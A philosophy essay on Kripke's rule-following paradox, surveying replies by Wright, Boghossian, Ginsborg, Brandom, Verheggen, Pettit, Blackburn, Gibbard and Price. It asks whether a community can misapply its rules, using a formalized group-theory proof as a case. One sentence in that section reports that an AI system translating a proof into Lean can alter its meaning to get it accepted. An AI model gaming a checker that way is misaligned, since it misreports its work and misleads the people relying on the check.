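Even if the woman means addition, she still has to apply it to 68 and 57. Wright and Boghossian have argued that taking meaning as basic doesn't explain how she can do this. Both consider cases like castling, in which a player draws a conclusion from a general rule. Wright thinks that if people followed every rule this way, they would face two regresses.

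The *inference problem* arises if drawing a conclusion means following a further rule, a rule of logic. To follow that rule, the player has to infer that she may draw the conclusion "I may castle". Before she can make this second inference she needs a third, and so on, so she would have to complete infinitely many inferences before she could castle.

The *minor premise problem* concerns the player's belief that the conditions for castling hold. She must reasonably believe that her king hasn't moved. If people reach every reasonable belief by following a rule, she must have followed another rule to reach this one, and to follow that rule she must already have reasonably believed that its conditions held. Some philosophers would say that the inferences are unconscious. Wright answers that this doesn't solve the inference problem, because an unconscious process can't complete infinitely many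 inferences either.

One response is that people can apply a rule without inferring anything from it. Boghossian has suggested this tentatively, but Wright finds it hard to see how someone could apply a general rule to a particular case without any inference. Miller adopts and develops the suggestion in *Wittgenstein and the Possibility of Meaning* (2024). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that nothing needs to come between accepting a rule and applying it. On this account, a child who writes 5 and carries 1 needn't infer anything from the rule for adding. She can apply the rule directly because other people have trained her in a practice of following such rules. Miller takes this to be what Wittgenstein meant by following a rule blindly.

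Miller also uses this idea to answer Kripke. For Miller, to mean something by "+" is to intend to use one's ability with the sign in line with the standard for using it correctly. Miller treats it as a primitive fact about Jones that his intention concerns addition and not quaddition. But Miller also thinks that the agreement human beings reach after similar training is part of what gives Jones's intention its content.

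Miller seems right that people must at some point simply act. The chess player may reason her way to castling, but she doesn't also have to reason her way to each step of that reasoning. It is less clear why acting without inference counts as following a rule and not merely conforming to it. A parrot can also be trained to say "125" whenever it hears "68 + 57". Miller can reply that the parrot doesn't intend to add, but Kripke's sceptic has already asked what makes an intention concern addition. Miller answers that it is a basic fact that the intention concerns addition, so he rules out quus in the same way as the non-reductionists Kripke had in mind.

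### Settled by the speaker's own judgment

Wright has tried to say more about meaning without reducing it to dispositions. He starts from a sharper form of Kripke's first complaint, that people know what they mean without inferring it, even though what they mean has to fit what they go on to do in new situations. Miller (2020), in *Verheggen on Davidson and Kripke on Rule-Following and Meaning*, compares this to his own intention to travel to Scotland later in the week, which he also knows without inference.

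Wright's explanation is that, under good conditions, a person's judgment about what she intends *makes* it true that she intends it. Her judgment doesn't detect a fact that was there already. Boghossian compares this with what is chic, which plausibly depends on what people judge to be chic. To find out whether a property such as blue depends on judgment in this way, Wright would start with a statement of this form:

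If conditions C hold, then S judges that a thing is blue if and only if it is blue.

Conditions C might include daylight and normal eyesight. Wright requires that we can know the statement to be true without investigating particular cases. C can't just mean "whatever conditions make S right", and whether C holds must not depend on which things are blue. Finally, there must be no better explanation of why these requirements are met than that S's judgments determine which things are blue. A good judge of shapes would fail this last test, because her ability to detect shapes that things have regardless of her judgments better explains her success.

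For meaning, C would require that the woman is sincere and isn't deceiving herself. If she judges under those conditions that she means addition, then she does, whether or not anyone else agrees. This neatly explains her authority about her own meaning, because on this view there is no independent fact that she could fail to notice.

Boghossian objects that her judgment must already have a content. It can make her mean addition only if it is a judgment about addition, and the sceptic will ask why it isn't about quaddition. If a further judgment settles that, the sceptic can ask the same question about that judgment. If no further judgment settles it, at least one content doesn't depend on judgment. Wright treats the notion of judgment as primitive, so he may accept this. In that case his account may help explain how the woman knows what she means, but it excludes quaddition only by assuming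 that she can already think about addition.

### What fits what came before

Ginsborg starts with what children can do before they have any rules to apply. A baby learns to clap whenever an adult claps, and an older child continues a pattern of dots and dashes. Ginsborg thinks these children also take what they do to fit what came before, so they are not merely reacting. She calls this kind of fit *primitive normativity*. A child can recognise that a step is appropriate without first grasping a rule that makes it so. On this view, to mean something by a word is to be disposed to use it in certain ways and to take each use to be appropriate in this primitive sense.

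This gives Ginsborg an unusual reply to the sceptic. In *Going on as one ought* (2020), she points out that the teacher in Wittgenstein's example tells the pupil to look at how he began the series, not to think about what "+2" means. She concludes that what the pupil should write depends on the numbers that came before, not on which rule he had in mind. Someone who has written 996, 998, 1000 can say that 1002 comes next without establishing that she was following "add 2". In the same way, the woman can defend her answer of 125 without proving that she meant addition in the past.

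One might object that the children are following the rule "do the same as before". Ginsborg replies that children learn the word "same" from examples, such as fetching things of the same colour. To learn it, they must already be able to recognise that a new use of the word fits the earlier ones, so this ability can't depend on a rule that contains the word.

Ginsborg thinks the norms come from human nature, not from the other people who usually provide the examples. Human nature also leads people to look where a finger is pointing and to feel that looking there is appropriate. On her view, then, agreement with other people doesn't make a step correct.

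Ginsborg's account probably doesn't exclude quus. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the correct uses of a word are those that the speaker is disposed to regard as appropriate. Smith, who never carries, regards 28 as an appropriate answer to 19 + 19, so the error problem returns. The finitude problem returns too, because nobody is disposed to regard anything as the appropriate answer to a sum too long to take in. Ginsborg could say instead that 1002 fits the earlier numbers and 1004 doesn't, whatever the pupil thinks, and she often writes as if this were so. She would then have to explain this fit or accept it as basic, as Shaw does with uniformity.

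### Keeping score

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom looks for the norms in how people treat one another. He argues that speakers keep track of what others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say. Suppose Jones tells a customer that he has 68 red apples, 57 green ones and no others. She takes him to be committed to having 125 apples, and she will object if he later says he has 5. If she challenges his claim and he can't defend it, she may stop treating him as entitled to it. On Brandom's view, what Jones means depends on what his words commit him to and what would entitle him to use them.

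These norms can't all be explicit rules, because people would need further rules to apply them. Nor can they all be regularities in people's behaviour, because a regularity fits many rules at once. Trafford explains in *Reconstructing Intersubjective Norms* that Brandom sees that people's habits of correcting one another also fit many rules. Brandom therefore holds that corrections can themselves be correct or incorrect, and that there are "norms all the way down".

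This account needs other people, because someone has to keep track of what Jones says. They don't have to share all his commitments, but this makes it hard to see how they understand him. If the customer believes that green apples are always sour and Jones doesn't, she will take him to be committed to having 57 sour apples, while he won't. Trafford argues that Brandom has to rely on a stable community, or on a logical structure built into what people do, to explain how people understand one another. Either would make the account circular, because the norms people need in order to talk to one another are supposed to come from their talking.

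Keeping score in this way rules out the original version of quus, since the customer holds Jones to 125. But nobody has ever corrected an answer about numbers too large for anyone to handle, so if the norms extend only as far as people's actual corrections, they don't rule out the redefined quus. If the norms extend further, Brandom has to explain what makes them norms for adding. Trafford proposes that norms are regularities that emerge as people adjust to one another. This may avoid the circle, but the regularities in people's actual responses fit the redefined quus as well as they fit addition.

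### Two people and a table

Claudine Verheggen gives other people a different role, drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson. He imagined a triangle formed by two people and something in the world to which they both respond. Suppose two people look at a piece of furniture. One calls it a table, and the other objects that it is a desk. They are responding to each other as well as to the furniture, and by talking it over they can agree on which of its features matter to the word "table". Verheggen argues that nobody can have a language or thoughts without having *triangulated* in this way. In her view, to think anything, people have to understand that they might be mistaken, and they can get this understanding only by talking to someone else about a world they share.

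She distinguishes her *interpersonalist* view from *communitarian* views, on which a speaker must mean by her words what the members of some community mean by them. McDowell's kind of appeal to customs seems to favour a communitarian view. On an interpersonalist view, a speaker must have used words to communicate with others, but she and they don't have to use the same words in the same sense. Smith could mean rectangular by "blue", as long as he has talked with other people and they can come to understand him. Miller argues that even Kripke's sceptical solution allows for this. People could say that Smith means rectangular by "blue" if he uses the word as they would use it to mean rectangular.

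Verheggen's requirement is still strong, because it implies that someone who has been alone since birth has no thoughts at all. When Jones rechecks a column of figures by himself, she can say that he learned from other people what a mistake is. She can't say this about Blackburn's islander, who might turn a face of his cube the wrong way and then turn it back. She would have to deny that he understands what he is doing, which is hard to believe because he can solve the puzzle whenever he likes.

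Triangulation doesn't exclude quus either. Two people can't look at addition together as they can look at a table. They can combine heaps of marbles and agree on the totals, but the heaps will all be small enough for the totals to fit both addition and the redefined quus. Verheggen thinks triangulation settles what people's words mean only if they already have thoughts and mean things by what they say, so she doesn't offer it as a way of reducing meaning to something else. Miller asks whether she can describe the process in more detail without making it just a process that ensures people mean what they say they mean. He also asks whether it can take place independently of the facts about meaning it is supposed to settle. If it can't, two people combining marbles agree about addition only because they already mean addition.

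## Can a whole community misapply its own rule?

Two people who push heaps of marbles together can agree on the total and both be wrong because neither noticed a marble roll under the table. Most people would say that two thousand people, or even everyone, could make the same sort of mistake. On the keeping-in-step view, 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 only because it matches what people who add say or accept. One person can then be wrong by differing from the rest, but it is unclear how everyone could be wrong together. Wright accepted this consequence in 1980, when he wrote that the community has no standard to meet.

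### An orchestra without a score

Blackburn describes a group for which Wright's conclusion would be true. Suppose an orchestra has no scores and no memory of how any piece goes, and any melody on any instrument is as good as any other. A violinist playing alone can't play a wrong note. But the orchestra may still care about harmony. If most of the players are playing notes from a C major chord, a violinist who plays a C sharp is wrong by the orchestra's standard, and the others can criticize him. The whole orchestra can't be wrong in this way, because if the others had all moved up a semitone, his note would have fitted and nobody would have made a mistake.

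Blackburn denies that making a judgment is like playing the violin in a group, where each player tries to fit in with the others. If everyone else suddenly began to say that 57 + 68 = 5, he would still be right to say 125, just as he would be right that daffodils are yellow "regardless of what the rest of the world says". Someone who adds 57 and 68 is trying to find their sum, and other people's answers are at most evidence of what it is.

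McDowell makes a similar point with his version of the order for a yellow flower. A man doesn't carry out the order just by bringing a flower that the bystanders approve of. McDowell thinks Wittgenstein insisted on a sharp distinction between "This is yellow" and "This would be called 'yellow' by speakers of English". Suppose the man picks a white rose under a street lamp that makes white things look yellow. Everyone there would call it yellow, and they would all be wrong. Zalabardo replies that shared inclinations only give "yellow" its meaning, which explains why the two sentences differ. To explain how the bystanders can be wrong about the rose, he would also have to say that their inclinations under the lamp don't count.

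These examples show that the keeping-in-step view conflicts with what people ordinarily believe, a conflict its defenders may be willing to accept. Boghossian thinks the defenders are best read as replacing the ordinary notion of truth, not analysing it. They believe the argument about rules has shown that the ordinary notion is unavailable and that agreement is the best substitute. He grants that agreement serves some of the same purposes, since a verdict that many people reach independently is usually one we have some reason to accept.

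### Agreement in form of life

In section 241 of the *Investigations*, an imaginary critic asks Wittgenstein whether he means that human agreement decides what is true and false. Wittgenstein answers that what human beings *say* is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. He adds that this is "not agreement in opinions but in form of life."

McDowell explains the contrast by pointing out that people can reasonably ask someone to justify an opinion. If a man thinks a florist has dyed a flower, he should be able to say why. But if he is looking at a red flower in good light and someone asks why he calls it red, he has no more basic reason to give. People have to agree in reactions of this kind before they can have opinions about flowers at all. This agreement gives them a language in which to make claims, but it doesn't settle which claims are true.

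In the next section, Wittgenstein says that what we call measuring is partly a matter of getting fairly constant results. If everyone got a different length each time, nobody would be measuring anything. People who measure rooms with a tape also have to agree on how to hold it and read it, but if the only tape in the village has stretched, they will all agree on the wrong length for every room. On this account, a community can be wrong about a great many rooms, but if its errors were too frequent and haphazard, its members would no longer be measuring.

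Blackburn's example of everyone answering 5 is close to that limit. McDowell quotes a remark in which Wittgenstein imagines calling a colour green when other people don't agree. Wittgenstein says he would be totally confused, might take them or himself for crazy, and might stop treating what they said as a judgment. Someone who was alone in answering 125 might feel the same. She could be right and still have lost much of her reason to trust herself, and she might wonder whether the others were still talking about numbers.

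### Mistakes that everyone would make

Boghossian's example is an ordinary mistake. He admits that on a sufficiently dark night he would call certain "horsey looking" cows horses, and he asks what would prevent "17,000 people just like me" from making the same mistake. Many mistakes are systematic in this way, because bad light or a good disguise has much the same effect on anyone with similar eyes and a similar brain.

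If the community's dispositions determine the correct use of "horse", then it is correct to call a horsey-looking cow a horse on a dark night, because people are disposed to do so. The word would therefore mean something like "horse, or horsey-looking cow on a dark night". Since nearly everything has some possible impostor, nearly every word would mean something equally strange. This seems a decisive objection to the version of the majority theory that counts all of the community's dispositions. Unlike Blackburn's example, it doesn't rely on the ordinary notion of truth, because even someone who has given up that notion will want "horse" to mean horse.

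Boghossian points out that the natural response, counting only what people say in daylight, when they can walk up to the animal, undermines the reason for bringing in the community. Defenders of the community view turned to other people because they couldn't separate one person's good dispositions from his bad ones. If daylight separates the community's good dispositions from its bad ones, it should also separate Boghossian's, since he too would withdraw the word "horse" in the morning. Agreement with other people then seems unnecessary.

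### Taking the same examples differently

Blackburn also argues that a community faces the same problem with its past as an individual does. He distinguishes a community's overall practice with a sign from its exposed practice, the finite part that people have shown one another so far. Suppose Ann, Bob and Clare learned "+" at the same school from sums with no number as large as 57. Ann took the sign to mean plus, and Bob took it to mean quus. Clare took it to mean a function that agrees with both up to that point and gives 7 afterwards. They have always agreed and have corrected one another's slips. When someone asks them for 68 + 57, Ann answers 125, Bob answers 5 and Clare answers 7.

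Blackburn calls a group like this a "thoroughly Goodmanned community", after Nelson Goodman, the philosopher who coined "grue". If the three functions differed only for numbers too large for anyone to handle, the classmates would never find out that they meant different things. The sceptic can ask what makes it true that real people are not in this situation. Real people can't answer by pointing to their agreement so far, because the classmates have agreed just as well.

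This argument supports Blackburn's claim that a community is no better placed than one person to answer the sceptic. It doesn't show that a community can be wrong, because if nothing about the classmates makes one function their common rule, they have no common rule to misapply.

Defenders of the community view can reply that Bob can object to Ann's answer, whereas her past self can't. But the group as a whole has nobody to disagree with it. The reply also doesn't show whether Ann, Bob or Clare gave the right answer. They may agree on 125 after discussion, and a finitist would say that 125 became correct only then. If 125 was already correct, something other than their agreement made it so.

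### Have they changed the rule?

Someone who thinks a community can't be wrong may say that people who all answer 5 to "57 + 68" haven't made a mistake but have adopted a new rule for "+". Blackburn accepts that there is nothing wrong with deciding to use a sign differently. If they have done that, their "57 + 68 = 5" doesn't contradict his "57 + 68 = 125". In the same way, an American who says that football players may carry the ball doesn't contradict a Briton who says that most of them may not.

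People's other behavior will often show whether they have changed the rule. Blackburn imagines a bricklayer whose foreman tells him to add bricks to a stack two at a time. If he takes this to mean two at a time up to 1000 and then four, he may react to the order differently from his workmates, perhaps because he can't carry four bricks. Now suppose the people who answer 5 to "57 + 68" are seating parties of 57 and 68. If they set out 125 chairs and are puzzled to find 5 written in the booking ledger, they still use "+" for addition and somebody has made a mistake. If they regard 5 as having nothing to do with how many chairs they need, they probably use the sign for something else.

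Some real cases are hard to classify. English speakers long called whales fish, and it isn't obvious whether they were mistaken about whales or used "fish" for anything that lived and swam in the sea. But the villagers with the stretched tape plainly haven't changed what "metre" means. They will withdraw their measurements once they compare the tape with an accurate one, just as people who called a cow a horse in the dark will correct themselves in the morning. If we insisted that they had all changed the rule and then changed it back, we would make shared mistakes impossible by definition.

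Anyone who says that people have changed the rule also assumes that the old rule did not allow the answer 5. A finitist can say this about 57 + 68, because people have done that sum before and answered 125. A new case has no earlier answers, so he can't distinguish a change of rule from a continuation of the old one. Someone who thinks the old rule already required a particular answer in the new case can make that distinction, but she can equally say that everybody has misapplied the old rule.

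### Agreement under good conditions

A more promising reply is that the correct verdict is the one people would agree on in favourable conditions or after investigating long enough. A whole community can then be wrong now, because its members would give a different verdict in better light or after another year of investigation. Philip Pettit has long argued for a view of this kind. He holds that people discover which conditions are unfavourable partly by looking for what explains their disagreements.

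In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) imagines creatures much like humans who don't yet follow rules, and asks how they could start. They would first become sensitive to things of a certain kind, as an animal does through conditioning. By acting together, they would become aware of the kind itself. By teaching and learning from one another, they would come to see that if two of them classify a thing differently, at least one of them "is not operating properly". Pettit is a realist about rules, and he uses this story to explain how people manage to follow them.

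Pettit's principle applies when people disagree. It doesn't imply that they are right whenever they agree, and his own example suggests that they may all be wrong. Someone might mistake a pepper for a tomato out of habit, until she bites into it and the taste raises a "red flag". Everyone at the table could have made that mistake, and one bite would expose it even if nobody had disagreed beforehand. On Pettit's account, then, a community can be wrong at a particular time and can discover its mistake from the object it misclassified.

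Boghossian has argued against the stronger view that being right consists in agreement under good conditions, because nobody can specify these conditions without already using the notion of meaning. Suppose Neil sees a currawong, a black and white Australian bird, in perfect light. He might still call it a magpie because he believes that magpies look exactly like that, or because he believes that the Pope is always right and the Pope has called this bird a magpie. A whole town could share either belief. Good conditions would have to exclude every belief that might mislead people about magpies, but specifying those beliefs requires an account of what beliefs are about. Boghossian adds that people ordinarily think of some matters, such as a thing's shape, as independent of anyone's abilities. If they are, no conditions could guarantee that people's agreement about them is correct.

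This is a serious problem for a theory that defines correctness by agreement, but it may not affect Pettit, who is explaining how an ability could arise. He does mention Miller's related worry that Pettit's explanation may presuppose the rule-following it is meant to explain. In *Pettit's Wittgenstein*, he also separates two questions. The first is why a word like "tool" means tool, and not tool-or-ornament, when people sometimes mistake ornaments for tools. The second, which he takes to be the real problem about rules, is how the property of being a tool can guide someone who can't define it. Boghossian's example of the cow raises the first question, so an explanation of how people are guided could succeed without explaining what makes the agreed verdict about the cow wrong.

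Appealing to the long run doesn't avoid the difficulty. People die and lose records, and the villagers may abandon their village before anyone checks the tape. The rooms will be the same length either way. The defender can say that the villagers *would* have agreed on the true length if they had kept investigating. But people also change their minds because of fashion or fatigue, so he has to say which changes of mind count as investigation, which is the same problem Blackburn faced with Smith's sums.

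### Forty years with a flawed proof

There is a recent real case in mathematics. A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine to give another, and each can be undone. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same are an example. Finite groups can be broken down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers can be broken down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all of them, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians.

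Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* presented the result to general readers in December 1985. Specialists later recognised that one part of the proof had never been finished, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published it in 2004. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that it had rewritten the whole proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but in 34 places the formal proof had to depart notably from the published one.

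The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. They had accepted the 1986 proof of this theorem for forty years, but Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that it depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem itself is true, and so is the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, reach it by a different route.

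On the ordinary view, the assertion was already false in 1986. A counterexample meets an assertion's conditions but lacks the feature that is supposed to follow from them, and by mathematicians' own rules one counterexample refutes a general claim. The proof was therefore invalid under those rules from the day it was printed, and everyone who accepted it misapplied the rules.

A defender of the keeping-in-step view can question whether the community ever applied its rules to this step. Plus, a mathematics magazine, cites the classification as a proof so long that only a few people in the world understand it. Most mathematicians took it on trust. Wright's 1980 view required the agreement people would give after due care, so the defender can say that a few specialists were out of step with what their colleagues would have said if they had checked. This is probably a fair description of how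 the error survived, and it makes the case a weaker example of everyone going wrong than the cow or the stretched tape. But the obvious explanation for why careful colleagues would have rejected the assertion is that it has counterexamples, which it had before any of them looked.

The defender can also say that the correction was itself an agreement. People came to accept a new verdict in 2026, and according to Plus, no self-respecting mathematician refuses to acknowledge a clear mistake that comes to light after publication. Any shared error we can name is indeed one that somebody has since recognised. But if agreement alone made a verdict right, the old verdict would have been right in 1986 and the new one right in 2026, and the change would not have been a correction. The defender needs a reason to give the later agreement more weight. Mathematicians have one in the counterexamples, which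 somebody had to find before anyone could agree about them.

Treating the computer as another party to the agreement doesn't help. People trust Lean because of how it checks proofs, and they correct it when it goes wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a false statement pass as proved. A successful check also doesn't show that the original written proof was correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change its meaning to get it accepted. In the classification, the people who directed the work openly replaced the flawed argument with a different one. The computer's acceptance of the new argument did not make the old assertion false.

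A finitist has to say that past uses of words like "group" and "follows" left the matter open in 1986, and that mathematicians made one decision then and another in 2026. Even calling something a counterexample would be part of the later decision. This is consistent, but very few mathematicians would recognise it as a description of what they did. Kripke's Wittgenstein has less difficulty here, because he never defined correctness as agreement. He can accept that once someone has produced a counterexample, mathematical practice entitles people to say the assertion was false all along, though nobody was in a position to say so in 1990. As with 68 + 57, he doesn't explain what made the assertion false in 1990.

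## Can one deny that there are facts about rules without contradiction?

Saying that the assertion was false in 1990 also implies something about its meaning, because a meaningless string of marks can't be false. Kripke's Wittgenstein denies that there are facts about what words mean, and several philosophers have argued that this denial is incoherent. People can say that there are no witches, or that moral talk doesn't state facts, without contradicting themselves. Boghossian explains why meaning might be different. An irrealist about witches or morals assumes that sentences have meanings and truth conditions. An irrealist about meaning has to assume this too, but his own view implies that there are no facts about meanings or truth conditions.

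### If every statement about meaning is false

An error theorist about witches holds that "Agnes is a witch" is an attempt to state a fact, and is always false because nobody is a witch. Boghossian's argument against the same view of meaning runs roughly as follows:

1. Every statement of the form "sentence S means that p" is false.
2. So no sentence means anything.
3. A sentence that means nothing can't be false.
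4. So no statement of the form "S means that p" is false, which contradicts the error theory.

Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, replies that all arguments of this kind beg the question. They assume that only meaningful sentences can be false, a principle that belongs to the ordinary way of thinking about meaning, which the error theorist wants to give up. The error theorist could avoid the contradiction by no longer calling statements about meaning false and saying only that there are no meanings, much as people say that there are no witches. But this would abandon error theory, which is the view that these statements are false.

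Someone who denies that there are facts about rules would also need something to replace the ordinary notion of truth. Wright points out that a statement's truth depends on what it means and on how the world is, so anyone who discards meaning must either discard truth too or rebuild it without any connection to meaning. Wright finds the prospect of rebuilding it "utterly daunting". The sceptic could also ask, about any new notion of truth, what gave a sentence one truth condition and not another.

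Wright also thinks it is a mistake to state the sceptic's conclusion as "all language is meaningless". Someone who argues that there are no facts about moral obligation shouldn't conclude that everything is permissible, because to call an act permissible is to say that nobody is obliged to refrain from it, which is itself a claim about obligation. Similarly, to call language meaningless is to make a claim about meaning. A non-factualist can avoid this mistake by refusing to call language either meaningful or meaningless as a matter of fact, but an error theorist can't, because he says that every claim that a sentence means something is false.

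An error theorist might keep talking about meaning because it is useful. J. L. Mackie thought moral judgments were all false, but that accepting some of them helped people cooperate. Similarly, people might agree to say "Jones means addition" only when his answers mostly match theirs, which would help them choose a grocer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this policy is itself a rule. The error theorist thinks every claim that someone has complied with a rule is false, so he can't say that anyone complies with this one, or that complying with it does any good.

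### If statements about meaning do not state facts

A non-factualist doesn't call "Jones means addition" false. He thinks people use the sentence for some purpose other than stating a fact. Wright argues that this view can't remain a view about meaning alone:

1. Statements about what a sentence means don't state facts.
2. Whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means.
3. So statements about whether a sentence is true don't state facts either.
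4. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.
5. So "snow is white" doesn't state a fact, and neither does any other sentence.

Wright supports the step to 3 with a comparison. Whether an exhibition is worth visiting depends partly on how well the curators have presented it. If good presentation isn't entirely a matter of fact, whether the exhibition is worth visiting isn't either. The step to 5 relies on the assumption that a sentence that states a fact can't be equivalent to one that doesn't.

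This conclusion also applies to the non-factualist's own thesis. Wright doubts that this is coherent, because a philosopher who separates fact-stating sentences from the rest presumably wants to have discovered the fact that some sentences don't state facts. Boghossian sympathises with Wright but can't find a contradiction. The non-factualist would have to admit that his thesis is only assertable, and Boghossian asks what is wrong with that. His question seems fair, because a thesis can apply to itself harmlessly, as "every English sentence has a French translation" does.

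Boghossian's own objection depends on a distinction between two ideas of truth. On a *deflationary* conception, someone who says "it is true that snow is white" is only saying that snow is white, and "true" doesn't stand for any further property of the sentence. On a *robust* conception, truth is a real property that some sentences have and others lack. Boghossian argues that a non-factualist about meaning needs truth to be robust, but can't allow it to be:

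1. A non-factualist about any subject says that some meaningful declarative sentences have no truth conditions.
2. If truth is deflationary, every meaningful declarative sentence has truth conditions.
3. So a non-factualist has to hold that truth is robust.
4. If truth is robust, there are facts about which sentences are true.
5. If there are no facts about what sentences mean, there are no facts about which sentences are true.
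6. So a non-factualist about meaning has to hold that truth is robust and also that it isn't.

A. J. Ayer's views illustrate the second premise. Ayer was a deflationist about truth who also thought that people use moral sentences to express feelings. In a 2015 paper that Price quotes, Allan Gibbard points out that Ayer should therefore have been willing to say "it is true that stealing is wrong". If Ayer opposed stealing, he could say that stealing is wrong, and on his own account the words "it is true that" add nothing.

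A non-factualist about morals can accept the whole argument, because he doesn't deny that there are facts about meaning. He can say that truth is a real property, that "snow is white" has it, and that moral sentences aren't candidates for it.

### A fugue and a novel

Miller and Anandi Hattiangadi have developed a newer form of the argument that doesn't depend on what truth is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!" Nobody thinks he is stating a fact, but the sentence still has correct and incorrect uses. Presumably, Glenn uses it correctly if and only if he plans to write a fugue. But it might be governed by a different rule, on which he uses it correctly if he plans to write a fugue before some future date, or a novel from that date on. Everything he has said and done so far fits both rules. If his sentence has a definite meaning,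 the argument goes, some fact about Glenn or the people he talks to must exclude the rule about the novel.

The same applies to "Jones means addition by '+'". Suppose a non-factualist says people use this sentence to vouch for Jones's sums. The sceptic can suggest they use it to vouch for his sums until next year and for his spelling after that. To exclude this, the non-factualist seems to need a fact about which rule governs the sentence, but he has said there are no such facts.

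In 1984, Wright had already made a similar objection to Kripke's appeal to assertability conditions. If nothing in a man's past behaviour or thoughts made it true that he meant addition by "+", then nothing made it true that he associated one assertability condition rather than another with "Jones means addition". The same would hold for everyone else, so there would be no facts about the community's assertability conditions either, and Kripke's claim that those conditions involve other people would not be factual.

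Kripke's Wittgenstein can reply that he never claimed there was such a fact. He can treat "the ordinary rule governs Glenn's sentence" the way he treats "Jones means addition", as something people are entitled to say given how Glenn talks and behaves. Anyone who insists that a sentence can have a meaning only if some fact gives it one is assuming what Kripke's Wittgenstein denies. Devitt's complaint that such objections beg the question seems more convincing here than in defence of error theory.

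Butler (2019), in *The Tenability of Meaning Irrealism*, finds no outright inconsistency in accepting the sceptic's argument, but thinks that nobody can live with the consequences. If nothing makes one use of a sentence correct and another incorrect, no sentence is correct by any standard, and Butler concludes that "there is no value in talking at all". This follows if the sceptic has also shown that people aren't entitled to call some uses correct, but Kripke's Wittgenstein thinks they still are. The dispute is therefore less about logical consistency than about whether people can be entitled to call a use correct when no fact makes it correct.

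### Blackburn, Gibbard and Price

Blackburn rejects the premise that a non-factualist must deny truth conditions to some meaningful sentences. If "it is a fact that Jones means addition" adds nothing to "Jones means addition", a philosopher can say both without relying on a robust notion of truth. He can also say that it is a fact that the ordinary rule governs Glenn's sentence. His view differs from ordinary realism in its account of what people are doing when they say such things. Blackburn treats the judgment that someone has followed a rule as a judgment about what is correct, and explains it as Hume explained moral judgment, starting from people's reactions and habits.

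Blackburn admits that he isn't sure how much comfort this should give. After hearing a similar account of ethics, someone might still ask, "Yes, but are there any moral facts on this account?" He says that this is a bad place to become puzzled for a person who thinks "it is a fact that" adds nothing, but he doesn't try to remove the unease.

Gibbard applied a related approach to meaning in his 2012 book *Meaning and Normativity*. Hill (2013), in a review also called *Meaning and Normativity*, notes that the book offers a solution to Kripke's paradox. Gibbard thinks that claims about meaning imply claims about what people ought to believe. For example, given what "nothing" means, anyone who believes that snow is white ought not to believe that nothing is white. This "ought" ignores practical consequences, so it would still hold if a demon threatened to blow up the world unless people believed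 both. Gibbard also thinks that claims about what one ought to do express plans. According to Morton (2014), in *Skookumchuck, Kiidk'yaas, Gibbard*, he takes these plans to consist partly of instructions to oneself. So someone who says that Jones means addition is roughly expressing a plan to accept "68 + 57 = 125" if they are ever in Jones's position.

In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, Boghossian argues that the "ought" in the snow example comes from belief, not from meaning. People ought to believe what they have good, undefeated evidence for, which explains why they shouldn't believe both claims about snow. Infants and many animals have beliefs but no language, so norms for belief can't all be norms for accepting sentences. Boghossian also worries that if talk about meaning expresses plans, then so does the claim that some sentences express plans while others state facts. An expressivist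 would presumably want that contrast to be a fact. Gibbard could reply by asking, as Boghossian did in 1989, what is wrong with admitting that it isn't.

Hattiangadi raises a different difficulty. She distinguishes a *straight* explanation of a kind of talk, which says what would make it true, from an *oblique* one, which describes the states of mind that people express by it. A moral expressivist explains "stealing is wrong" obliquely, by describing people's disapproval of stealing. The expressivist assumes that this attitude is about stealing and leaves others to explain how attitudes can be about anything. Gibbard can't leave that to others, because he is trying to explain talk about meaning and content. He has to say what makes a plan to answer with sums a plan about sums and not about quums. Hattiangadi concludes that he needs a straight explanation, which expressivists hope to avoid.

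In his 2018 reply, Gibbard accepts that there may be a straight explanation and denies that this is a problem for him. He compares meaning with goodness. A hedonist has a straight explanation of goodness, because he thinks that being good consists in being pleasurable, which is a natural property. But his claim is still an ethical one, and if Ayer was right, anyone who makes it is saying "Hurrah for all and only what's pleasurable". Similarly, meaning addition might consist in having certain dispositions, but the claim that it does would still express a plan. For Gibbard, only the *concept* of meaning is normative, and the property it picks out can be entirely natural. He therefore rejects the assumption that an expressivist about meaning must deny that any fact excludes the rule about the novel.

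Gibbard's answer seems to remove the contradiction. It also suggests a reply to Guardo, who asked why Jones's sober dispositions, and not those he has on LSD, should settle what he means. Gibbard could say that this question is about which answers to accept in Jones's position, and that one answers it by making a plan. But he needs a natural property that belongs to people who add and not to people who quadd, and dispositionalists have had trouble finding one for numbers too large to handle. He can plan to accept the sum however long the numbers are, but the sceptic will ask whether that plan concerns sums or quums. Gibbard can only treat this as another question about content and answer it with another plan. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain what makes any of the plans about addition.

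Huw Price, a *global expressivist*, thinks that all talk, including physics, needs the kind of explanation that Blackburn gives for ethics. He thinks Blackburn's position is unstable because it covers only some subjects. If a philosopher can explain, without mentioning moral facts, why people call moral claims true, the same methods should work for science. A deflationist about truth also cannot say that science has a more genuine kind of truth than ethics. Price therefore accepts something very like Wright's conclusion that non-factualism spreads to every sentence, and sees no harm in it. Like Blackburn, he rejects the premise that a non-factualist must deny truth conditions to some meaningful sentences. He can say that every meaningful sentence has truth conditions, but only in the deflationary sense.

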